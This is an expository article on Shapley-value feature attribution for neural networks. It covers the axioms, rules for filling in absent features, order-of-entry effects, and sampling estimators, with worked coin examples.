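# Shapley-value feature attribution for neural networks: order sensitivity and conceptual soundness

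## How Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs

A Shapley value is one player's share of what a group of players earns together, calculated from how much that player adds on joining each possible smaller group. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how their members might split the proceeds. Machine learning researchers later used it to explain predictions. They treat the model's inputs as the players and the prediction as the earnings, and each input's share counts as its contribution. The method is an obvious choice for neural networks because they combine their inputs through thousands or billions of learned numbers, hardly any of which mean much on their own.

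People often want such an explanation because they suspect that the model gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. A language model might judge a sentence correctly because it has learned how word order carries meaning, or only because certain words tend to appear together. Researchers call a model conceptually sound if it works through concepts appropriate to its task. Whether Shapley values can reveal that a model is sound or unsound in this sense depends a good deal on "order", which has two easily confused meanings here.

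### What an explanation has to account for

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The chance of survival across all passengers was 32%, but a naive Bayes classifier (a simple model that treats each piece of information as separate evidence) put hers at 67%. An explanation has to account for the difference. Her sex raised the prediction, her ticket class lowered it, and her age lowered it slightly. Sex, class and age are features, which are parts of the input that can receive credit. A feature's attribution is the number a method assigns to it as its share of the prediction.

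Anyone can read attributions for naive Bayes directly from its formula because each feature has its own term, but a neural network has no such terms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a network on the same data. It gave the woman a lower chance of survival, and their method traced this to a much heavier penalty for third class.

Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far a network's prediction moves gives misleading results when features overlap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so each scores zero, although together they determine the result. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, give a companion example with AND, a classifier that outputs 1 only for people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either age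 or income alone has no effect. The same problem arose when Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence when varied alone.

So the features have to go in and out in groups, and that is where the game comes in.

### Players, coalitions and the value function

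The model's features are numbered from 1 to $n$ and form the set $N$. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$. The features in $S$ count as known, and the rest count as absent. The value function $v$ gives the model's output, $v(S)$, when only the features in $S$ are known. An ordinary network needs a complete input, so the absent features must be filled in, typically with values drawn from other data, and $v(S)$ is then the average output over the draws. When feature $i$ joins coalition $S$, the output changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$.

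Game theorists usually require the empty coalition to have a value of zero, but a model still outputs a prediction when no features are known, such as the 32% in the Titanic example. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) turns a model into a proper game by subtracting this baseline, $v(\varnothing)$, from the value of every coalition. The marginal contributions stay the same because they are differences between coalition values, so the baseline cancels.

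As a small example, suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent fair coins both show 1, and 0 otherwise, and that both coins do show 1. With neither coin known, the average output is the probability of two 1s, so $v(\varnothing) = 0.25$. With one coin known, the other shows 1 with probability 0.5, so $v(1) = v(2) = 0.5$. With both known, $v(1,2) = 1$. The total to divide between the coins is therefore $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$.

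One way to divide it between the coins is to reveal them one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. The order of entry is the sequence in which features join the coalition, and two coins have two possible orders.

| Order of entry | Credit to coin 1 | Credit to coin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 1, then coin 2 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Coin 2, then coin 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
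| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The coin that enters second gets twice as much credit as the first, even though the model treats them identically. Averaging over both orders removes this difference and gives each coin 0.375.

### The formula, written two ways

The general rule does the same for $n$ features, which have $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders of entry. Write $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

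$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Datta and colleagues picture players walking into a room one at a time in a random order, each collecting whatever their arrival adds. Shapley (1967) describes the value similarly in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

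Most machine learning papers print a different-looking formula, a weighted sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} c_S \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad c_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The two agree, and the reason is a piece of counting. The marginal contribution of $i$ depends on who is already in the room and not on how they lined up to get in. For exactly the members of $S$ to be there when $i$ arrives, they must come first, in any of $|S|!$ sequences, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ features must come afterwards, in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences. The same difference therefore appears $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ times in the sum over orders. Collect the repeats and the second formula drops out.

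With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions and 1/3 for the pair. Every coalition size gets the same total weight. Datta and colleagues describe this as picking a size from 0 to $n-1$ uniformly at random, then picking a coalition of that size uniformly at random. With 20 features, the single empty coalition therefore has a weight of 1/20, as much as all 92,378 coalitions of nine features combined. As a result, the model's behavior when almost all or almost none of the features are missing has a disproportionate effect on the Shapley value.

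Twenty features have about a million possible coalitions, and each additional feature doubles that number, so for most networks people estimate Shapley values from a sample.

### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders seems fair, but other schemes might too. The usual argument for averaging is that it gives the only division that satisfies a set of axioms describing what a reasonable division should do. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) states four axioms.

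- Efficiency: the attributions add up to everything there is to share, $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Linearity: for two value functions $u$ and $v$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha \phi_i(u) + \beta \phi_i(v)$. If a model averages the outputs of two networks, its attributions are the average of theirs.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
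- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal credit. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. (Shapley's own list had three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency already left null players with nothing.)

A quantity that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use makes it fairly easy to see why no other rule will do. For each non-empty coalition $W$, let the interaction $I(W)$ be the part of $v(W) - v(\varnothing)$ that the interactions of the smaller coalitions inside $W$ do not already account for. Any game is then a sum of very simple games, one per coalition, each paying $I(W)$ once all of $W$ is present and nothing before that. Within one of these simple games the axioms leave no choice. Features outside $W$ are null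 players and get zero, those inside are interchangeable and get equal amounts, and efficiency fixes the amount at $I(W)/|W|$. Linearity then obliges us to add the pieces up:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{W \ni i} \frac{I(W)}{|W|}.$$

Each of the two coins contributes 0.25 alone, and together they contribute 0.75, so their interaction is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Each coin gets half of the interaction, for a total of 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, as before. The same method gives credit to both values in the OR example, where hiding one at a time gave them zero. If each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the baseline for 1 OR 1 is 0.75. Learning one value raises the output by 0.25, and so does learning both, so the interaction is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and each value receives 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

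Datta and colleagues question the additive part of linearity. They object that multiplying the measured quantity by a constant would have to multiply every feature's influence by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. This example does little to undermine the axiom, since efficiency already makes the total scale by that constant. The Shapley value can also be justified without linearity. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is the only method satisfying efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, which replaces both linearity and the null-player axiom. Monotonicity requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the feature gets at least as much credit in the first game.

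Another worry is that the axioms cover all possible games, while the user has only one model and one input. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to impose the axioms on games made by adding and subtracting the subgames of a single game, which are the versions of it in which only some of the players take part.

Symmetry is harder to do without. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive uniqueness from local accuracy (the baseline plus the attributions equals the output), missingness (features absent from the original input get nothing) and consistency, which is close to Young's monotonicity. Van Batenburg showed with a counterexample that symmetry is also needed, although the paper calls it redundant. The counterexample credits features in one fixed order of entry, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(1) = v(2) =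 1$ and $v(1,2) = 3$. If feature 2 always enters first, it gets 1 and feature 1 gets 2, whereas the Shapley value is 1.5 each. The fixed order satisfies all three of the paper's properties and fails only symmetry. The case for averaging over every order equally thus rests on the judgement that interchangeable features deserve the same credit, and someone with a reason to treat them differently can reject that judgement and keep the other properties.

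The theorem also takes $v$ as given. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently define different games, so their Shapley values can differ even though the values are unique for each game.

### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians used the Shapley value before machine learning researchers did, some of them without realizing it. They wanted to measure how much each variable contributes to a regression's fit, which is hard when the variables are correlated because the coefficients become unreliable. According to Pintér, in *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland split the fit among the variables in 1991 exactly as the Shapley value would, and Stufken pointed this out a year later. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, deliberately applied the Shapley value to the same problem, though Pintér notes that they did not know of the earlier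 work.

All of this work divided up the quality of a whole model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead divided single predictions, from any type of classifier, including neural networks. Their previous method retrained the classifier for every subset of features. Their 2010 version queries one trained classifier with some of the feature values replaced, as most such methods still do. In 2016 Datta and colleagues applied the Shapley value to auditing automated decisions. They imagine a moving company whose hiring system receives both an applicant's gender and their ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, and a discrimination case could depend on which one the system uses.

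*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) called the attributions "expectation Shapley values". In 2017, Lundberg and Lee gave them their current name, SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the model's expected output given the known features. They also showed that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a baseline plus one number per feature, so the uniqueness result applies to all six. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Van Batenburg reports that the 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2025.

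### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution for a single prediction is local. A global attribution describes a feature's importance across a whole data set. The natural way to compute it is to average the local attributions, but this requires care because positive and negative values can cancel. In the coin example, the first coin's attribution is 0.125 for (1,0), −0.375 for (0,1), −0.125 for (0,0) and 0.375 for (1,1). Its average over these four equally likely inputs is zero, even though the model uses the coin.

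Frye and colleagues avoid the cancellation by explaining, for each input, the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If $f_y(x)$ is the probability that model $f$ assigns to class $y$ for input $x$, their global value is

$$\Phi_f(i) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\phi_{f_y(x)}(i)\right],$$

the average over inputs $x$ paired with their true labels $y$. When the right answer is 0, pushing the output down now counts in a feature's favour. Each coin gets 0.1875, and the two together make 0.375. That total has a meaning. The model is always right, whereas someone who drew answers at random from its outputs on unrelated inputs would be right 62.5% of the time, and the coins share the difference. A global value is in this sense a share of the model's accuracy.

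The alternative is to make $v$ itself a global quantity, as the regression researchers did with fit. Datta and colleagues set $v$ to the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, so the Shapley values show which features are responsible for the disparity.

### Order of entry and input order

Suppose the input is the sentence "dog bites man" and each word is a feature. There are six orders of entry. In one of them, "man" enters first, then "dog", then "bites", so the network receives a sentence with only its third word known, then one with its first and third words known, then the full sentence. Each known word keeps its place in the sentence, so the calculation never varies the input order, which is the sequence of words in the sentence. The three words can also be arranged in six ways, but these arrangements are distinct from the orders of entry. "Man bites dog" is a different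 input with its own attributions, and it could come up while explaining "dog bites man" only if the replacements for absent words happened to produce it.

This is harmless for a table, where column order doesn't matter, but order does matter in text. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, observe that earlier applications of Shapley values to text and other sequences treated them like tables and gave no credit to order. The attribution of "dog" does reflect its position in one way, because the network receives the word in first place and may respond to that. But the attribution combines the credit for being "dog" and the credit for coming first in a single number. Changing the order in which the words enter can't separate the two, because even if they always entered from left to right, "dog" would still be in first place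 every time the network received it.

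## Filling in absent features, and when the order of entry changes the credit

The value function $v(S)$ depends on what the analyst puts in place of the absent features. That choice determines whether a feature the model ignores can still receive credit, and it affects whether the order of entry changes the credit.

### Three rules for filling in

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $x_S$ its known features and $\bar{S}$ the set of absent features. The replacement values for the absent features come from another input, $x'$.

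A fixed baseline uses the same reference input every time, such as an all-black image or a table row with every feature at its average:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}).$$

Independent filling-in draws $x'$ from the data without regard to the known features, and averages the output over the draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\left[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})\right].$$

Conditional filling-in draws only replacements that are plausible given the known features:

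$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\left[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})\right].$$

Suppose a row of census data lists marital status as "never married" and the relationship feature is absent. Independent filling-in may supply "husband", an example from Frye and colleagues' paper on asymmetric values. Conditional filling-in would avoid this contradiction. If the features are statistically independent, the known ones carry no information about the absent ones, so the two rules give the same result.

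When filling in absent features independently, an analyst can copy them all from one other example, which preserves the links among them, or draw each one separately, as Datta and colleagues did. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this choice changes even the total credit to be divided. For example, a model might multiply the values of two fair coins, each 0 or 1, that always match. For the input (1,1), the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0.5 if both values are copied from one example and 0.25 if they are drawn separately, so the credit to be divided is 0.5 with copying and 0.75 with separate draws.

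For text, the usual fixed baseline is a mask token, a placeholder that many language models learn to treat as a hidden word. If only "fun" and "but" are known in the review "plot is fun but confusing", the network receives "[MASK] [MASK] fun but [MASK]". This keeps the known words in their places, but the network may have seen few sentences made up mostly of masks. Another option is to delete the absent words, leaving "fun but". This moves "fun" from third place to first, so the measured change reflects both the missing words and the new positions of the remaining ones. A third option is to sample replacement words, either at random from other texts or from a language model that proposes words to fit the known ones.

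The meanings of sampled words can distort the credit given to the word being added. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tried both kinds of sampling on this review with a version of the language model BERT that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Suppose "is fun but" is known and "plot" is about to enter. One conditional draw produced "practice is fun but brief", which the model rated negative with probability 0.51. With "plot" restored, the probability fell to 0.03. Adding "plot" therefore appears to lower the probability of a negative rating by 0.48, though much of that drop may be due to the word "practice". When the sampled last word was "vague" instead of "brief", the sentence with "plot" was rated negative with probability 0.71. Averaging over many draws should reduce the effect of such accidents, but random sampling usually misplaced "plot" and "but" relative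 to Lu's reference ranking of the five words, however many draws it used. This is only one review, and the reference ranking was itself an estimate, which Lu chose by testing rankings that language researchers had suggested.

### A copied feature

An example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the disagreement over which rule to use. Feature 1 is a fair coin and feature 2 is an exact copy of it. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the copy. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the attributions must sum to 0.5.

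| | Independent filling-in | Conditional filling-in |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v(1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(2)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v(1,2)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Credit if feature 1 enters first | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Credit if feature 2 enters first | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Average | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The copy's credit depends on $v(2)$, the average output when only the copy is known. Independent filling-in tosses a new coin for feature 1, so the output averages 0.5. Conditional filling-in gives feature 1 the same value as the copy, which is 1. Under conditional filling-in, the copy therefore gets all the credit if it enters first and none if it enters second.

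Zero seems right because the model doesn't use feature 2, but 0.25 also seems reasonable because a person who knew only feature 2 could predict the model's output perfectly. To get zero, independent filling-in has to evaluate the model at (0,1), an input that can never occur. That does no harm here because the model is a simple formula, but a neural network might output anything for such an input.

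### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling-in, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so they approximated them with independent filling-in. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and independent filling-in is correct, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version better. The software package *shapr* was built to do that, and the paper *shapr* (2025) argues that independent filling-in gives misleading results when features depend strongly on each other.

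Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find out what one input does, you set it by hand and leave the others alone, so they keep their usual distribution. This is an intervention in the sense used in causal inference, and it gives the formula for independent filling-in. Observing that feature 1 equals 1 is different, because the observation also changes what to expect of feature 2.

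The null-player axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never changes $v$. Conditional filling-in satisfies this axiom even when it credits the copied feature, because learning that feature raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axiom to apply to the model $f$ instead, so that a feature the model never uses gets zero. Conditional filling-in often fails this version. When they fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, the model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling-in still credited the other seven.

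They also found a practical problem with estimating conditional averages. The simplest method is to average over the training examples that match the known features exactly. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact measurements, this patient is the only match once a single feature enters, and $v$ jumps to the final prediction. Whichever feature enters first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives all ten features equal shares regardless of the model. Researchers get around this by accepting near matches or by modelling the distribution, but then the attributions depend on how they do it.

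Independent filling-in has the opposite weakness, since it tests the model on inputs that make no sense. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit whose absent pixels come from other digits, which leaves a jumble. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two, a relationship that almost any independent draw for that column breaks. The model has learned little about such inputs, yet its outputs on them go into the explanation. Kumar and colleagues also describe how Slack and others exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminate against real people but appear unbiased on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP software generates.

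This matters even without a malicious designer. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Independent filling-in gave sex zero credit in the altered version, while conditional filling-in gave similar attributions for both versions. They conclude that independent filling-in can hide bias. A defender of Janzing and colleagues' position could reply that zero is correct, because the altered network no longer responds to the entry for sex and presumably gets much the same information from features such as marital status. The two camps disagree about whether "using sex" means responding to that input or to the information it carries.

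The same paper has an experiment on outliers that is harder to dismiss. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to separate the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares of credit to those five features. With independent filling-in, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional filling-in failed far less often. Independent filling-in mixes features from different data points, which creates new outliers, so the model already classified the input as an outlier before any of the five odd features had entered.

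Conditional filling-in avoids this because it runs the model only on realistic inputs. It therefore gives identical attributions to any two models that agree on all such inputs. Frye and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They show that as a model approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional $v(S)$ approaches the true probability of the label given the features in $S$, which depends only on the data. They checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features. The conditional values for a single random forest agreed with the values from separate forests trained on each of the 1,024 subsets of features.

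For testing conceptual soundness, this looks more like a drawback. If one network uses word order and another relies on which words tend to appear together, but they agree on every sentence that people actually write, conditional filling-in gives them the same attributions. Independent filling-in might give them different attributions, but only because it also tests them on sentences that nobody writes.

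Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses a model only to learn about the data. The paper tests one case of each.

For the loans, they fitted a linear model of default risk and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling-in. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear. With weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, independent filling-in gives feature $i$ a credit of $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the prediction drops when that feature moves to its average.

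For the gene test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional filling-in spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than independent filling-in did. But they also found that independent filling-in spreads the credit when the model itself spreads weight across correlated genes, so changing the model is an alternative to changing the filling-in rule. They conclude that attributions should be true to the model in most uses of explainable AI. Both tests used linear models, so they don't show how much damage unrealistic inputs do in a neural network.

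Kumar and colleagues are less hopeful and call the choice a catch-22. Besides the problem of unrealistic inputs, they point out that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. In the model that outputs 1 only if two independent coins both show 1, each coin gets 0.375. Adding a third feature that copies the second coin changes no prediction, but it raises the first coin's share to about 0.417 and gives the second coin and its copy about 0.167 each. The first coin gets more credit when it enters after the second coin's result is known, which now happens in two thirds of the orders instead of half.

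Researchers still disagree about how to fill in absent features, and inconsistent terminology makes the debate harder to follow. In 2020, Frye and colleagues described independent filling-in as the standard implementation, whereas *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives that status to the conditional version. A reader who sees "SHAP values" in a paper therefore needs to check which rule produced them.

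### When every order gives the same credit

In the copied-feature example, the order of entry mattered under one rule and not under the other. To see why, suppose features $i$ and $j$ enter one after the other, straight after coalition $S$. If $i$ enters second instead of first, its credit changes by

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The expression is the same with $i$ and $j$ swapped, so each feature gains or loses the same amount by entering second. For the two independent coins, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, so each coin adds more once the other is known. For the copied feature under conditional filling-in, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, because each feature makes the other redundant.

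The order makes no difference at all exactly when $v$ is additive, meaning that there is a fixed number $a_i$ for each feature such that

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

for every coalition $S$. One direction is immediate. If $v$ has this form, then feature $i$ adds $a_i$ whenever it enters. For the other direction, suppose each feature gets the same credit in every order, and call that credit $a_i$. Any coalition without $i$ can be the group that enters just before $i$, so $i$ must add $a_i$ to every such coalition. Now build up $S$ one feature at a time from the empty coalition. Each step adds that feature's number, and the total is the formula above.

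Whether $v$ is additive depends on both the model and the filling-in rule. Suppose the model is a sum of separate terms, $f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, as every linear model is. With independent filling-in, an absent feature contributes the average of its own term, whatever else is known. When feature $i$ enters, the output therefore changes by

$$g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)],$$

which does not depend on the coalition. So if different orders give different credit under independent filling-in, the model cannot be a sum of separate terms. It must contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

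Conditional filling-in also makes the order matter because learning one feature changes the expected values of the features linked to it, and so changes their terms in the sum before they have entered. The copied-feature model has no interactions, since it returns $x_1$, but its credit moves entirely from one feature to the other when the order changes. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the input (1,1,1), where each feature had an average of zero. The credits were 1, 2 and 3 with no variation between estimates when the features were independent, but the estimates varied and took longer to settle when two or more features were correlated.

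Order dependence can therefore come from interactions inside the model and, if the filling-in is conditional, from dependence among the features. An ordinary Shapley value averages over both without separating them. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, make a similar criticism of importance scores for whole data sets. They derive a way to split each score into the feature's standalone contribution, the part due to interactions and the part due to dependence.

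The two sources can also cancel. Take the model that outputs 1 only if both coins show 1, but let the coins match two thirds of the time. Under conditional filling-in, the input (1,1) gives $v(\varnothing) = 1/3$, $v(1) = v(2) = 2/3$ and $v(1,2) = 1$. Each coin adds exactly 1/3 whether it enters first or second, because the interaction in the model raises the credit for entering second and the dependence between the coins lowers it by the same amount. So if the orders agree on a single input, that is only weak evidence that neither source is present.

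### Why independence is not enough

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict relapse in colorectal cancer from gene activity, tumour stage and a few other variables. It recommends asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only some orders of entry, here those where the genes come before the tumour stage. A supplement states that the symmetric and asymmetric versions have "identical expressions" if the calculation assumes independent features, which appears to consider only one of the two sources.

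That is true of the examples they work through, which are all linear, but not in general. If the model is $\beta_1 G + \beta_2 D$, where $G$ is a gene and $D$ the disease state, both with mean zero, independent filling-in gives $\beta_1 G$ to the gene and $\beta_2 D$ to the disease state in either order. In the two-coin model, the features are independent, yet whichever coin enters second gets twice as much credit as the first. A method that allows only one order will therefore give different credit from the Shapley value for that model.

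With more features the gap can be much wider. Sundararajan and Najmi had already published an example in which a model multiplies three independent features that are usually 0 and rarely 1. For the input (1,1,1), the Shapley value gives each feature almost exactly a third of the credit. If the features always enter in the same order, the last one gets nearly all of it. When each feature has a 1% chance of being 1, the shares in order of entry are about 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99. Kumar and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a product of independent features that each average zero. The output then averages zero until every feature is known, so the last feature to enter gets all the credit for the prediction.

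Van de Wiel and colleagues needed to assume a sum of separate terms as well as independence. Their main analysis doesn't rely on the mistaken claim, because it uses conditional filling-in, but the claim does affect how to read the results. Their best model is a type of random forest, which can contain interactions. When credit moves between genes and tumour stage as the allowed orders change, some of the movement could therefore come from interactions rather than from the genes' influence on the tumour.

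Frye and colleagues also overlooked interactions when they introduced asymmetric values. They had causes such as age and sex enter before effects such as education. They wrote that this order never lowers a cause's global credit, and raises it only if the cause helps to predict an effect that the model uses. The two independent coins show that this is not true in general. Having coin 1 always enter first lowers its global credit from 0.1875 to 0.125.

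### What the average hides about redundant features

Even when dependence between features is the only source of order sensitivity, averaging over orders can hide information an analyst would want. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain of three features leading to an outcome, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. $X_1$ has a variance of 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The value of a coalition is how much knowing its features reduces the squared error of the best possible prediction of $Y$. Knowing $X_1$ alone reduces it by 1, $X_2$ alone by 2 and $X_3$ alone by 3. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features add nothing, because they affect $Y$ only through $X_3$.

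| Order of entry | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
| Credit to $X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Credit to $X_3$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11/6 | 1 |

Its average credit of 5/6 makes $X_2$ look nearly half as important as $X_3$ and doesn't show that one could drop $X_2$ without any loss. The separate orders do show this, because $X_2$ gets zero whenever $X_3$ has already entered. MinShap replaces the average with the minimum, which is 0 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 1 for $X_3$. The minima no longer add up to the total of 3, so MinShap doesn't divide the prediction among the features and only sorts them into redundant and non-redundant.

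The chain also shows how much the credit depends on the filling-in rule. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X_3$. If an analyst used that formula as the model with independent filling-in, $X_3$ would get all the credit in every order, so averaging over orders would lose no information. Any credit for $X_1$ and $X_2$ comes from the information they carry about $X_3$, as with the copied coin.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined, provided that a condition they call null monotonicity holds. It requires that a feature which adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Interactions can violate this. If the outcome is 1 when two independent fair coins differ and 0 when they match, neither coin helps on its own, so both have a minimum of zero, even though together they determine the outcome.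 Even when the condition holds, MinShap marks two exact copies of a feature as redundant, because each adds nothing once the other is included. An analyst who discarded both would lose the information they share.

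## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of orders

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for most networks, so software estimates them from a sample of orders or coalitions. Two runs on the same model and input can therefore give different values.

### Permutation sampling

The most direct estimator follows the picture of players walking into a room in a random order. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) credits it to a 2009 paper by Castro and others. It has four steps:

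1. Draw an order of entry at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Compute the baseline, $v(\varnothing)$.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, recompute the output after each, and record the change as that feature's credit.
4. Repeat for $m$ orders and average each feature's credits.

One order takes $n+1$ evaluations of $v$, because the output after one feature enters is also the starting point for the next. Each evaluation may take many calls to the model, one for each draw of replacement values. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) counts these calls for a forecasting model with 2,184 input features. Ten orders, each run forwards and backwards with 100 draws for the absent features, require 4,368,000 calls for a single explanation.

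If $\Delta_i^{(k)}$ is the credit that feature $i$ gets in the $k$-th sampled order, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_i^{(k)}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's credit across orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. A feature that adds the same amount in every order has no sampling error, so the features with the noisiest estimates are also the ones whose credit depends most on the order of entry.

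In the two-coin game, each coin gets 0.25 when it enters first and 0.5 when it enters second, so $s_i = 0.125$. The standard error is about 0.04 with ten orders and 0.0125 with 100. If coin 1 enters first in seven of ten orders, it gets 0.325 and coin 2 gets 0.425, instead of 0.375 each. About a third of ten-order samples are at least this lopsided, and only a quarter give the coins equal credit. The two coins' errors are equal and opposite, so the gap between the coins has a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.056 if the errors were independent.

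The lopsided credits still add up to 0.75, as they would in any sample, because the changes along any single order sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The SHAP software guide *Permutation explainer* points out that the estimates sum exactly to the prediction however few evaluations the user runs. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the shares are accurate.

The standard error is a better guide. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that the sampling errors approach a normal distribution, so with enough orders about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. The R function *permshap* keeps drawing orders until the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions.

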